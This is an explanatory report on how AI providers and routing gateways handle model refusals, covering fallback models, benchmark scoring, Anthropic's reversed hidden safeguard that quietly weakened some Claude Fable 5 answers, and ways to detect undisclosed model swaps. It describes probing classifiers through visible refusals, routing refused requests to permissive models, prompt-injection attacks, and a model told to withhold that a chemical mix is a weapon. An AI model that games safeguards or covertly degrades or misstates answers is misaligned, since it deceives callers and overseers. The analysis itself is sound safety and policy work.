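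### What applies to GPT-6

OpenAI's descriptions of its GPT-6 safeguards don't mention an automatic switch to a weaker model. For models classified as High or Critical for cybersecurity, OpenAI's API rules allow it to return errors and temporarily suspend access. OpenAI says Codex has different safeguards, so the API rules don't show whether Codex reroutes requests.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes training GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship model, to refuse harmful cybersecurity requests more reliably, along with extra protections against misuse. According to Notebookcheck, a technology news site, ChatGPT and Codex prompt the user to review a flagged action before Astra continues. Tasks sent through the API stop instead, since an automated caller has no user to review the action.

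OpenAI's trusted-access programme still matches safeguards to a model's capability. Customers with Daybreak Blue, the lower level of access, get fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but Astra and the newer GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.2 Sol keep their standard safeguards. Customers with Daybreak Red, which requires stronger verification, get fewer refusals on all of these models.

OpenAI suggests that Daybreak Blue customers either use Astra with its standard safeguards or switch to a model such as GPT-6 Sol. This is much like a fallback, except that the customer makes the switch. A security company could automate the switch by trying Astra first and sending any refused request to GPT-6 Sol with the reduced safeguards turned on. Unless OpenAI approved it for the programme, the company with the nightly job would gain less, because GPT-6 Sol would apply its standard safeguards too.

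### What a score means when two models answered

A fallback makes a benchmark score harder to interpret. Suppose the first model declines a share f of the questions and gets a share p of the rest right, and the fallback model gets a share q of the declined questions right. The combined score is (1 − f)p + fq. If f is small, this is close to the first model's accuracy. As f grows, the score depends more on the fallback model's accuracy.

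Okonkwo and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5 a set of medical licensing questions. It refused 222 of them and answered 36 incorrectly, for a score of 79.7% with refusals counted as wrong. Opus 4.8 was among the models that correctly answered 215 of the questions Fable 5 refused or got wrong, so it must have correctly answered at least 179 of the refused ones.

If Opus 4.8 had answered the same way when used as a fallback, the combined score would have been between 93.8% and 97.2%. The other three models scored within that range. A hospital choosing a system would find the combined score more useful than 79.7%, because it reflects the answers doctors would receive. But it wouldn't show whether Fable 5 has more medical knowledge than Opus 4.8.

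The rare-disease test is more extreme because Fable 5 refused nearly every case. If Opus 4.8 had answered all the refused cases as the fallback, it would have supplied over 99% of the diagnoses, and a table listing the result under "Claude Fable 5" would have credited them to the wrong model.

The UK AI Security Institute has built tools for handling refusals into Inspect, its software for testing models. By default, Inspect treats a refusal like any other output. The agent under test usually stops, and the scorer typically gives it zero. UK AISI warns that this zero looks exactly like a genuine failure at the task.

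An evaluator can avoid this in two main ways. The setting `fail_on_refusal` turns each refusal into an error, which makes it hard to miss. By default, one error stops the whole test, so evaluators who expect many refusals have to tell Inspect to record the error and continue. The setting `fallback_models` uses Anthropic's fallback, and Inspect then records which model produced each response and how many requests the fallback model served in each task.

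That count can exceed the number of refusals. In the 50-step break-in investigation, one refusal at step 10 could make sticky routing send every later step to Opus 4.8. If each step is one request, Inspect would count 41 requests served by the fallback model, although a classifier declined only one. The count of 41 better reflects how much of the work Opus 4.8 did, while the number of refusals is more useful for judging how often the classifier stepped in. Inspect keeps both numbers because it records a step sent directly to Opus 4.8 with an empty list of switches.

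Inspect's fallback total can also include fallbacks from models other than the one under test. Many evaluations use a second model to grade the answers, and a grader that reads malicious code may trigger a classifier too. Inspect groups fallbacks by the model requested and the model that answered, so if the evaluator uses Fable 5 both to do the task and to grade it, the summary combines the fallbacks from both roles. Someone has to open the detailed log to separate them.

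When a fallback succeeds, Anthropic's current sample gives the category of the first model's refusal in the `fallback` block. UK AISI says the API doesn't report why the first model declined, but it is probably describing an earlier format, since the sample in Anthropic's June guide didn't include the category. The category is worth saving because an evaluator could use it to check whether the `bio` classifier or something in the prompt caused the refusals in a biology test.

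Evaluators often ask each question several times and average the results, which may cause a further problem. Anthropic recognises a conversation by a hash of its opening text, so five copies of one question sent within an hour might be treated as the same conversation. Fable 5 would then attempt the question only once, and Opus 4.8 might answer the other four copies directly. Anthropic doesn't discuss this case, but evaluators can check for it by looking at which models ran in each attempt.

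How to score refusals depends on what the evaluator wants to know. A customer who plans to use the same fallback should look at the combined score of both models. A researcher who wants to know what Fable 5 can do needs the score for its answers alone, and has to allow for the refused questions being harder or easier than the rest. In a test of whether a model could help with a cyberattack, the combined score could understate the risk, because Opus 4.8 might fail at tasks that Fable 5 could have completed if someone had got past the classifier.

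Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, labels some of its Claude entries "with fallback". This is better than not mentioning the fallback model, but the label alone doesn't show how many answers that model gave. Two entries could have the same label even if the fallback model gave 1% of the answers in one and 40% in the other.

A combined score can also change even if neither model does. If Anthropic makes its `cyber` classifier less strict, Fable 5 will answer more of the questions itself. If Anthropic recommends a different fallback model for the category, requests that use the default setting will go to that model without any change to the evaluator's code. The evaluator can prevent the second problem by naming the fallback model in the request. For the first, the evaluator can publish the test date and the share of answers that came from each model.

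## Should a caller be told that it was refused, and why?

An evaluator can publish which model answered each question only if the provider reports it. In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with one safeguard that reported nothing to the caller.

### The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released the model on 9 June with a 319-page system card, a document on its abilities, risks and safeguards. The launch post covered the safeguards for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using one model's answers to train another). When one of these safeguards flagged a request, Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and Anthropic told the user.

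Anthropic described a fourth safeguard only in the system card, not in the launch post. It applied to requests "targeting frontier LLM development", such as building the systems that train large models. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but less well, and Anthropic wrote that the safeguard would "not be visible to the user". Anthropic has since replaced that passage, but Willison (2026) quotes the original in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*.

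Anthropic listed three possible methods: changing the prompt before it reached the model; using steering vectors, which are numbers added to the model's internal calculations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction; and parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which adjusts a small number of the model's weights. It expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

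Anthropic wanted to avoid speeding up other developers, who might build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards. Its terms already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but it wanted a safeguard that would also stop people willing to break them.

The backlash began within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026, in Fortune) includes some of the reactions. Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, called it "appalling" to lose access for his work in "an under the table fashion". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour.

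In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Lambert called the cybersecurity and biology filters frustrating but accepted that Anthropic was entitled to use them, because it told users when they triggered. He asked why Anthropic hadn't built a classifier to downgrade AI research requests in the same way.

Anthropic agreed to do so late the next evening. A spokesperson told Fortune, "We made the wrong tradeoff," and apologised. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) dates the rewritten passage to 11 June. In Claude's apps, flagged requests now go to an Opus model and the user sees a notice. API callers get a refusal signal, as they do for the other classifiers.

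Fable 5's safeguards that rerouted requests to another model were visible from the start. Its hidden safeguard kept the request on Fable 5, so a deliberately weakened answer would still carry that model's name. Some news reports confused the two kinds of safeguard. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* wrongly described Fable 5 as quietly rerouting requests to a lesser model. It also said that the documentation didn't disclose this, but Anthropic had described the hidden safeguard on page 13 of the system card.

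### Anthropic's case for hiding it

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a statement to developers in which Anthropic explained why it had hidden a safeguard. Anthropic said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, and that takes time. A hidden one can target requests more narrowly, so Anthropic could release the model quickly "with very few false positives".

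Visible refusals make it easier to get forbidden help with a training system, because a user can change a phrase, resend the request and see at once whether it got through. To prevent this, the provider also has to block requests near the boundary, more of which are harmless. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of the system card on the forum LessWrong, compares a visible downgrade to an "oracle" that anyone can consult about what triggers the classifier.

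A caller can often identify a visible refusal from one attempt, but if the safeguard is hidden, they have to judge whether the answers have got worse. Suppose the model normally completes 80% of a set of coding tasks and the safeguard lowers this to 60%. Telling the two rates apart by the usual statistical standards would take about 80 tasks that might trigger the safeguard and another 80, equally difficult, that wouldn't.

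The visible biology filter also produced false positives. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that, the day after Fable 5's release, the filter sent the question "What is protein?" to a weaker model. Soon afterwards the same question got a normal answer. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* defends accepting such false positives because misuse in biology could be catastrophic. Anthropic now sends flagged biology requests to the newer Opus 5.

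Later evidence weakens the case for hiding the frontier-development safeguard. By September, about three months after launch, Anthropic had measured few false positives in its visible `frontier_llm` category. If that measurement is right, hiding the safeguard may have gained Anthropic little more than an earlier release.

### What callers lose

Suppose a hidden safeguard made the nightly job's model worse at labelling reports that quote malicious code. It might label a "critical" report "medium". The label would be in the right format, the response would end normally, and the four morning counts would still add up to 10,000. Without a refusal, no fallback would start, and the developer wouldn't know to reword the request or ask for trusted access.

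Hidden changes can also distort research results. Anthropic tested Fable 5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of programming tasks, alongside Mythos 5, which has the same weights but fewer safeguards. Mythos 5 scored 88.0%, Fable 5 scored 84.3% and Opus 4.8 scored 82.7%. Anthropic could explain the gap between Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because it knew that 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts had triggered a refusal and continued on Opus 4.8. If a hidden safeguard had lowered the score instead, an outside tester would probably have concluded that Fable 5 was the weaker model.

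According to the revised system card, early prototypes of the hidden safeguard caused "repeated reasoning failures". Someone who saw these failures without an explanation would have had good reason to blame the model.

A hidden safeguard can do wider harm by making people doubt answers it never touched. The LessWrong review argues that a hidden safeguard on 0.03% of requests could do more damage than a visible one on 0.3%, if it makes people suspicious about 3%. Out of a million requests, the hidden safeguard would weaken 300 answers and cast doubt on 30,000, while the visible one would downgrade 3,000, with a notice each time. Nobody has measured how many answers people actually doubted. Lambert, a critic of the policy, praised its quick reversal but added that this did "not fully address the trust that has been broken".

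The same review points out that every AI company trains its models to avoid some material in ways users can't see, so Anthropic's critics already faced some hidden limits. That is a fair point, but a limit from training is part of the model that outside researchers test. A provider can, however, change a safeguard that runs alongside the model at any time without changing the model's name.

### Four levels of disclosure

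| Disclosure | What an honest developer can do | What someone testing the boundary learns | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Very little, unless the answers are noticeably bad | Only what many comparisons reveal | Fable 5's original safeguard on frontier AI development |
| The fact of refusal | Count refusals, set reports aside, use a fallback | Whether each version of a request got through | OpenAI's `content_filter`; Claude refusals with no category |
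| A broad category | Fix some known causes, choose a suitable fallback, apply for trusted access | Which kind of safeguard to work around | Claude's refusal categories; Azure's risk categories; OpenAI's `cyber_policy` |
| A full explanation | Correct the exact passage, or show that the refusal was a mistake | What to change | Not standard for safety filters at Anthropic, OpenAI or Microsoft |

A caller learns a lot just from knowing that it was refused. With six requests, it could find a single trigger sentence in a 64-sentence report by the halving method that researchers used on the encyclopedia texts. This can help an honest developer diagnose a false positive or an attacker find the words to disguise.

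Adding a category to the refusal helps the developer much more than the attacker. Someone who asks for malware and gets `cyber` back learns almost nothing. But a developer who gets `reasoning_extraction` can remove the "reasoning" field from the prompt, and a laboratory that keeps getting `bio` knows which access programme to apply to. A category does help an attacker whose request touches several forbidden areas, because it shows which one to work on first.

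Azure goes slightly further by rating the severity in each category. The rating gave the customer with the blocked purchasing request a clue to the cause. But an attacker can also watch the rating fall as they change the wording, and so learn that they are getting closer to passing the filter even while it blocks every attempt.

A full explanation might identify the passage that triggered the filter and the rule it broke. That would save an honest developer a lot of work, but it would also show an attacker what to change to get past the filter. Model-written refusals sometimes include a detailed reason, but a program can't assume the reason is accurate.

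The best default is probably to tell callers about every refusal and its broad category, and to give fuller explanations privately to customers whose identity and purpose the provider has checked. Providers can then make probing expensive by charging for refused requests and limiting suspicious accounts.

### Can a caller detect an undisclosed switch?

Checking the model's name in the response, as the Codex user did in February, works only if the sender reports it honestly. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) studies providers that secretly use a different model from the one they advertise and bill for. Such a provider could use the other model for only a random share of requests, or recognise test questions and send those to the advertised model.

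Researchers have therefore looked for evidence in the text of the replies. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test in which the auditor runs a copy of the advertised model, with the same weights, and measures the surprise of each reply, meaning how improbable its words are under that model. Each reply gets the score z = (S − E) / σ, where S is its total surprise, E is the expected surprise under the model and σ is the standard deviation.

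Honest providers use different settings, such as temperature, which can make all the replies more or less surprising. The auditor corrects for this by choosing the temperature at which the scores balance around zero, then counts the replies that still score above 3 and compares that count with what the real model produces under a range of legitimate settings. Too many outliers suggest that a second model wrote some of the replies.

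An audit of 200 replies cost less than 16 US cents in API charges and took a few minutes of computing. No honest service tested had a false-alarm rate above 6.9%. The table shows how often the test caught a provider that secretly switched 10% of requests.

| Advertised model | Secret substitute | Replies of up to 30 tokens | Replies of up to 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Older Qwen3.6-27B, from an outside company | 33% | 69% |
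| Qwen3.8-27B | Older Qwen3.6-27B, from Qwen's developer | 42% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Related Gemma-4-26B | 89% | 100% |

The test has the most trouble detecting a switch to an older model from the same family, and a switch after a refusal may well be to such a model. It also requires the advertised model's weights, which Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish for models such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra.

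A bigger problem is that the researchers simulated switches at random, whereas a safeguard reacts to the content of a request. An auditor who sent only ordinary questions about code and mathematics might never trigger it. Even if the auditor drew 200 requests at random from real traffic, a safeguard that affects 0.03% of that traffic would affect none of them about 94% of the time. The auditor would do better to send harmless requests that resemble the ones the provider is likely to flag.

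Fable 5's hidden safeguard would have been harder still to find, because no second model was involved. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) is closer to that case because it also tried to detect altered versions of the same model, including fine-tuned ones. But when the API-TAIL researchers adapted that test to allow for different honest settings, their version never detected a 10% switch with 200 requests.

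Other methods don't need the weights. *KBF* (2026) compares a relay, a service that resells access to other companies' models, with the official API for the same model. In simulations, it caught 95% of relays that switched models on as few as 15% of requests. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) also relies on a trusted source of the advertised model, and warns that changes to system prompts or settings can cause false alarms in some other tests. These comparisons can expose a dishonest relay, but the official API is no longer a reliable reference if the provider itself switches models.

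*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) presents a method for estimating how many requests an audit will need, so the auditor can tell beforehand whether a small amount of switching is detectable at a reasonable cost. If the auditor already has a fingerprint of the substitute model, the method can also estimate what share of requests that model answered.

Switches in the middle of a conversation are harder to detect, because the second model reads the first one's text and may pick up its habits. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) warns that relays could exploit this by switching later and keeping the advertised model's text in the conversation. An agent that changes models at step 10 of a break-in investigation could be hard to audit for the same reason. For now, a company using a closed model cannot reliably detect an occasional switch that its provider wants to hide.

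### Is there a duty to disclose?

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* argues that an undisclosed model switch breaks the "implicit contract with the user". This describes what a customer reasonably expects but doesn't settle what the law requires in any country, which could also depend on the customer's agreement with the provider.

A duty to tell callers could cover the general policy or each request. Anthropic disclosed its general policy on 9 June. A customer who read page 13 would have known that Fable 5 might weaken some answers, but not which ones. Only a duty to report each case would have prohibited the safeguard.

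Anthropic now says that customers "should have visibility into the safeguards we have in place, and why". Its system card explains how the company reports refusals and fallbacks, but Anthropic rewrote the card two days after publishing it, so the description isn't a permanent guarantee.

A company that depends on the answers could ask for a contract that requires the provider to name the model behind every response and to report any safeguard that blocked or weakened the response. The reporting requirement matters more for the nightly job, because Fable 5's hidden safeguard would not have violated a contract that required only the correct model name.

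## What do independent routing services do with a refusal?

A gateway routes each request to a provider, and its main purpose is to stop requests from failing. A contract with one provider is less useful if another company's gateway controls the routing.

OpenRouter, a company that sells access to many providers' models through one API, lists four common reasons a request fails: the provider is down, the caller has hit a rate limit, the text is too long for the model, or the model refuses because of content moderation. A program that calls one provider directly must handle each of these itself. A gateway like OpenRouter can send the request elsewhere, but the gateway can also fail, as it did in August 2025, when a database outage stopped OpenRouter's routing for about 50 minutes.

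Gateways can also save money. When several companies host the same model, OpenRouter first tries those without a significant outage in the last 30 seconds, favouring the cheapest. It is about nine times as likely to start with a host that charges $1 per million tokens as with one that charges $3.

Handling refusals and server overloads with the same code is convenient, but it can lead the next model to do work that the first provider decided against, not just work that the provider lacked the capacity to do.

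### Another host or another model

A gateway can send a failed request to another host of the same model. *Claude Fable 5*, a page by the web hosting company Vercel, lists Anthropic, Amazon and Google as hosts for that model on Vercel's gateway. A gateway can also send the request to a different model, such as one made by Google.

OpenRouter changes hosts automatically but changes models only if the developer supplies a list, because it considers changing models "a decision only you can make". ngrok's gateway works similarly. A plain model name covers every host of that model, starting with the company that made the model and then resellers, and the developer using the gateway has to list any other model separately.

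The training that makes a model decline some requests is the same on every host, so changing it requires switching models. The filters around the model can differ between hosts, however. Azure adds its own to OpenAI's models, and OpenRouter's moderation errors include the name of the provider that required moderation. OpenRouter still responds to a moderation refusal by switching models, on the grounds that another host can't fix the problem. If only one host's filter blocked an incident report, another host might have labelled it with the same model, keeping the labels on one scale.

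### What each service does

OpenRouter's *Model Fallbacks* says that, by default, any error, including a moderation flag, can trigger the next model on the caller's list. The sample list falls back from Claude Sonnet to MythoMax, an open model with 13 billion parameters. The sample question is about the meaning of life, so the example doesn't show that customers use the list to get around refusals. But elsewhere OpenRouter's suggested remedy for a moderation refusal is to "try an unfiltered model".

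OpenRouter triggers a fallback only on errors, so a refusal in ordinary text doesn't trigger one. Its documentation is less clear about Claude's classifier refusals, which Anthropic returns as successful responses. OpenRouter accepts Anthropic's `fallbacks` setting and says it takes effect on outages, rate limits and moderation, "not only on refusals". That wording implies that these refusals trigger a fallback, but the errors-only rule implies that they don't. A developer would have to test which happens.

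OpenRouter and Anthropic both use the name `fallbacks`, which could also mislead developers. OpenRouter does its own routing instead of using Anthropic's feature, so Anthropic's limits on what triggers a fallback and which models it can use don't apply. If a developer changed only the address and API key in a script, the same `fallbacks` line would follow different rules.

LiteLLM, documented in *Fallbacks (Provider Failover)*, is gateway software that a company can run on its own servers. It translates different providers' policy errors into one type, `ContentPolicyViolationError`, and has a separate setting, `content_policy_fallbacks`, for the models to try next. The company with the nightly job could let any of three models take over during an outage but send refused reports only to a model it had tested on violent and chemical incidents.

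Leaving that setting empty may not stop refused requests from moving to another model. When text is too long and no specific rule matches, LiteLLM uses the general fallback list, and it may do the same for policy errors. A developer can turn off all fallbacks for a request or an access key, but this also removes the job's protection against outages.

LiteLLM's policy setting is triggered by an error, so a Claude refusal returned as a success probably wouldn't activate it. CodSpeed's *fix(responses): map refusal stop_reason to incomplete status in streaming* lists a change to LiteLLM that marks such refusals as "incomplete" in streams, which also suggests that LiteLLM treats them as unfinished answers rather than errors.

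Vercel says that when Claude Fable 5 refuses a request, its gateway retries the request on the next model in the developer's list. The sample list in Vercel's *Model Fallbacks* starts with Fable 5, followed by Claude Opus 5 and then Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, so a request that both Claude models refused would go to another company.

Cloudflare's gateway follows a simpler rule, moving to the next entry on the list after an error or a timeout, according to the company's *Fallbacks*. Zuplo's *Fallback Models* describes a narrower rule for failed requests, which covers timeouts, network failures and a few error codes that usually mean a temporary fault.

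Nous Research's *Fallback Providers* covers Hermes Agent, an AI agent with its own fallback code. Hermes switches models after rate limits, server errors, failed logins and repeated empty replies. When a model explicitly refuses, Hermes ends the attempt and shows the user the refusal, with any category and explanation. Without this rule, Hermes could treat a blank refusal from Claude as one of the empty replies that trigger a fallback.

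Hermes could still treat some blocked requests as failed logins. It immediately switches providers on error 403, which Nous Research lists as a failed login, but OpenRouter returns a 403 when a customer's own content filter blocks a request. If Hermes were using OpenRouter, it might send the blocked request to another provider.

| Service | Refusal returned as an error | Refusal returned as a success | Refusal in ordinary text |
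|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter | Tries the next model listed | Documentation unclear | Returns it as an answer |
| LiteLLM | Tries the models listed for policy errors | No trigger described | No trigger described |
| Vercel | Tries the next model listed | Tries the next model listed, for Claude Fable 5 | No trigger described |
| Cloudflare | Tries the next entry listed | No trigger described | No trigger described |
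| Zuplo | Returns the error unless its code suggests a temporary fault | No trigger described | No trigger described |
| Nous Research's Hermes Agent | Depends on the code; 403 triggers a switch, 400 isn't listed | Stops and shows the refusal | No trigger described |

The format of a refusal can therefore matter more than the reason for it. If Azure blocks an incident report with a 400 error, Cloudflare's gateway tries the next model, while Zuplo's returns the error. If Claude's classifier blocks the same report, Cloudflare's gateway would probably pass the empty answer back to the script.

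### Does a pool of models have one refusal policy?

The tianpan.co blog post *The Provider Failover That Swapped Your Safety Policy Mid-Conversation* opens with an illustrative case. A user has spent twelve turns asking an assistant about prescribing a controlled substance. During the thirteenth answer, the provider fails and the gateway switches to a second provider, whose model refuses the same line of questioning because it follows a different policy. The post argues that teams add backup providers to improve uptime without asking their safety staff to review the resulting mix of policies.

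Models can refuse the same requests at very different rates. In Kanke's tests with requests for bad arguments, GPT-5.5 refused 52.8% on average and DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 0.3%. Suppose a company lists GPT-5.5 first and DeepSeek second, and OpenAI is down 1% of the time. If only outages trigger a fallback, the company's overall refusal rate on those requests is about 52.3%, close to GPT-5.5's usual rate, even though DeepSeek answers nearly all of them during an outage.

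Falling back after refusals changes the policy much more. If the gateway tries the next model after every refusal, the caller gets a refusal only when every model on the list refuses. With GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek, this would happen for at most 0.3% of Kanke's requests. Adding models can lower this share but not raise it, and one permissive model at the end of the list makes the earlier refusals almost irrelevant. In practice, a gateway would miss many refusals like those in Kanke's study because they are ordinary text.

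Switching providers can also discard some of the context behind an earlier decision. Some models return their reasoning in encrypted form for reuse on the next turn. A different provider can't decrypt it, so LiteLLM drops it, though it keeps a readable summary in some formats. The new model then has to start its reasoning over. If the first model's reasoning at step 10 identified a file as suspicious, the model that takes over at step 11 may not receive the reasons.

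The blog post recommends keeping each conversation with one provider. This would have helped the user in its example until the outage, but the gateway still has to move the conversation if that provider fails. The recommendation wouldn't help the nightly job, which starts a new conversation for every report. The company could forbid fallbacks for that job. According to Nous Research, a scheduled task in Hermes fails if the developer has tied it to one provider and that provider fails. If the company's job worked the same way, a provider failure would leave it with missing labels instead of labels from a model the company hadn't chosen.

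tianpan.co also suggests testing every provider's refusals before adding it to the pool, tracking refusal rates by provider, and applying one safety policy in the gateway to whatever the models produce. The first two are sensible and fairly cheap. The shared policy has a limit that the post passes over, which is that a gateway can block an answer but can't make a model write one. It produces uniform behaviour only if it is at least as strict as the strictest model in the pool, and honest callers would then get more refusals.

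Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, make a more general version of the argument. They call a production router "also a safety policy" because it decides how much competence, evidence and oversight each request gets. They propose scoring a system by the value of its correct answers minus the cost of computing, retries, human review and expected failures. They set a fixed limit on severe failures so that savings elsewhere can't make up for them. For the nightly job, this would mean capping the share of critical reports the system misses, then finding the cheapest arrangement within that cap. The paper is conceptual and doesn't measure how well this works.

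### Can a router choose the safest model?

A gateway could try to avoid the problem by predicting which model will handle each request safely. In *False Floors*, Bhatti and Vaddina (2026) found that much of the apparent success or failure of this safety routing depends on what researchers compare it with.

Researchers usually compare a router with the best single model, and at least one major benchmark picks that model by looking at the test results. A company can't do this, because it has to choose a model before it knows what people will ask. Bhatti and Vaddina therefore compared the router with two single models, one chosen using the test data and one chosen using the training data.

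Their main dataset has 393 harmful requests in seven categories and answers from 44 models. They counted an answer as harmful if either of two AI judges did. To imitate a change in traffic, they trained the router on some categories and tested it on others. They repeated this with many random pools of two, three and five models, and with all 44. The table shows the average share of harmful answers. The router's figures are calculated from the published differences.

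| Models in the pool | Best single model, chosen with hindsight | Single model chosen in advance | Router |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.7% | 23.0% | 22.3% |
| 3 | 12.8% | 19.5% | 18.1% |
| 5 | 6.5% | 16.2% | 13.9% |
| 44 | 0.0% | 11.3% | 8.2% |

The router looks poor compared with the second column and slightly useful compared with the third, which is the fair comparison. But most of that small gain didn't come from matching models to requests.

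The router scores each model as s = λp + (1 − λ)m, where p is the predicted chance that the model will answer this request harmfully and m is the average of that prediction over all requests. It picks the model with the lowest score, so it judges each request separately when λ = 1 and always picks the same model when λ = 0. When Bhatti and Vaddina tuned λ on the training data, they got 0 in every test with three, five or 44 models, and in four of the five tests with two. In those tests the router sent every request to one model, which was sometimes better than the one the simpler method chose.

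The router did much better when the test requests came from the same categories as the training requests, beating even the model chosen with hindsight by an average of 1.5 to 3.6 percentage points. A company whose requests hardly change might therefore benefit from safety routing. On most nights, the incident reports would probably resemble the router's training requests, but a report of a new kind of chemical leak might not.

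These results have several weaknesses. The single model's advantage from hindsight was 11.3 points in the full pool, but only 1.2 points when one of the two judges decided alone. Only three of seven safety datasets passed the test, set in advance, for whether changing categories increases this advantage. Removing the 100 copyright requests from the main dataset cut the effect of changing categories in two-model pools from 4.1 points to 1.1.

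The study also tests routers that choose a model before any model answers, whereas most gateways change models after something goes wrong. A separate part of the study, which is closer to a fallback, uses records of agents that read files containing hidden malicious instructions. Agents that pointed out the instructions caused harm in 0.4% of runs, compared with 63% for agents that didn't, so the warning looks like a good safety signal.

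But an attacker who knew which model was running could choose wording that cut GPT-5.4's warnings from 22.6% of runs to 3.0%. Bhatti and Vaddina used the records to simulate a system that hands the task to a fallback model whenever the agent gives no warning. The attack reduced harm by 4.9 to 10.6 percentage points when the fallbacks included Claude Sonnet 4.6, which resisted most of the attacks. Without that model, the attack increased harm by 2.3 to 8.9 points. The simulated system used its fallback on at least 94% of tasks, so its safety depended almost entirely on the fallback model.

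A company might respond by putting the safest model last on its list. However, the model with the lowest harm in the pool of 44 refused harmless requests 1.62 times as often as the median model. In the nightly job, such a model might refuse many of the same reports as the first model.

### The choices open to a gateway

A gateway that treats refusals like outages helps honest callers when a model wrongly refuses a harmless request. The company gets its 300 labels before morning without writing any code. The gateway also helps someone who wants malware, because it automatically sends the refused request to other models that might comply. The first provider loses control over requests it declined and earns nothing from the replacement answer if a competitor supplies it.

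Gateway billing may make this search cheaper. OpenRouter tells customers that they pay only for the successful run and can be "aggressive with fallbacks". Vercel also bills for the model that completes the request. If a gateway absorbs Anthropic's charges for refused requests, those charges won't discourage anyone from probing Anthropic's safeguards. However, OpenRouter warns that some customers have reported paying for failed requests, so its policy may not always work as described.

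Stopping on a refusal, as Hermes does, respects the first provider's decision and makes the refusal hard to miss. However, honest callers have to handle mistaken refusals themselves or wait for a person to do it. A gateway can reduce this burden by letting developers opt in to a fallback for refusals, separately from the one for outages. LiteLLM's separate setting is close to this, provided that an empty list means no fallback for refusals.

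A gateway could also allow fallbacks only to models that the first provider has approved. AWS applies this rule to refunds on Claude Fable 5. When Fable 5 refuses, AWS can return a token with the refusal, and the customer can redeem it as a credit by retrying on a valid fallback model. Honest callers often still get an answer, and Anthropic decides which of its models is safe enough. But an approved list can also protect a provider's revenue, since Anthropic's list contains only Claude models. A gateway also can't apply this rule to a provider that doesn't publish a list.

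A gateway can pass on the reason for a refusal. OpenRouter's moderation errors include the reasons and up to 100 characters of the flagged text. That is more than Anthropic, OpenAI or Microsoft normally reveals, and it helps both honest developers and attackers.

Callers need to know which model answered to interpret the results, and naming it gives an attacker very little. OpenRouter puts the name in the response. Cloudflare returns a step number, where 0 means the first model on the list and 1 the second. LiteLLM logs the model group the caller requested and the number of fallbacks. Vercel records every attempt, including any error. Its sample record identifies the same attempt as Claude Opus 5 in one field and Opus 4.8 in another. The sample is probably out of date, but a company would be wise to save both fields.

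The most defensible default for a routing service is probably to switch hosts freely during an outage but stop on a refusal unless the developer has chosen a fallback specifically for refusals. The service would also report every model that refused, along with the one that answered. Honest companies would need to make one extra decision when they set up the gateway. A determined attacker could also turn on the fallback, so this default mainly prevents accidental changes of policy.

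### Who is responsible?

Vercel tells customers that their use of Claude Fable 5 through its gateway is "subject to Anthropic's Terms & Privacy Policies". This makes the customer responsible for following Anthropic's rules. It doesn't settle whether Vercel has any duty to respect a refusal, or whose rules apply when Anthropic's model refuses and a Google model answers instead. Presumably the customer has to follow each company's terms when using that company's model.

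How a provider enforces its rules depends on whose account sends the request. With LiteLLM, a company normally uses its own keys, so the provider can suspend that company directly. Vercel's sample record lists the credentials as `system`, which probably means Vercel's own. When a routing service uses its own credentials, many customers share one account, and the provider needs something like OpenAI's end-user identifiers to tell them apart.

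Splitting requests between providers also makes misuse harder to detect. Vercel's *Claude Fable 5 access restored on AI Gateway* explains that Anthropic keeps the model's prompts and answers for 30 days because some misuse shows up only across many requests. If a gateway sends each refused request on to Google, Anthropic sees a series of refusals, while Google sees what look like ordinary requests. Only the gateway can connect the two, so it is best placed to notice a customer who sends a thousand refused requests through every provider on its list.

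## How should a model decline when its reader may be a program?

Gateways and safety filters operate outside the model, which controls only what it writes. It usually has to write a refusal without knowing whether a person, a script or another company's gateway will receive it.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

Both companies publish a document on how their models should behave. OpenAI often revises its document, the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list a revision on 18 August 2026 that added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

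The 27 October 2025 edition of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) states that a model used through the API "has no way of knowing" whether there is an end user besides the developer, and that a program often consumes the output and needs a precise format. It still says the model should normally treat the user as the recipient if the conversation contains a user message. But developers also put all kinds of data in user messages, so an incident report can reach the model in the same way as a person's question. Many of the Spec's sample refusals end with an offer or question that a script can't respond to, such as whether the user would like an analysis of a song instead of its lyrics.

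The Spec ranks refusing below a good answer but above lying, including lying by omission. In one example, a developer allows only metric units and a user asks for the distance to the sun in miles. The model should say that it can't answer in miles and then give the distance in kilometres, because giving the kilometres alone would mislead the user.

The Spec makes an exception for dangerous information. If someone describes mixing three chemicals in a certain order to find out whether the result is a weapon, a refusal would confirm that it is, so the Spec has the model reply that it isn't aware of any such application. OpenAI expects prompts like this to be extremely rare in normal use. But a company that uses a model to screen thousands of chemical procedures might send them regularly, and it could record "no known application" for the dangerous procedures it was trying to find.

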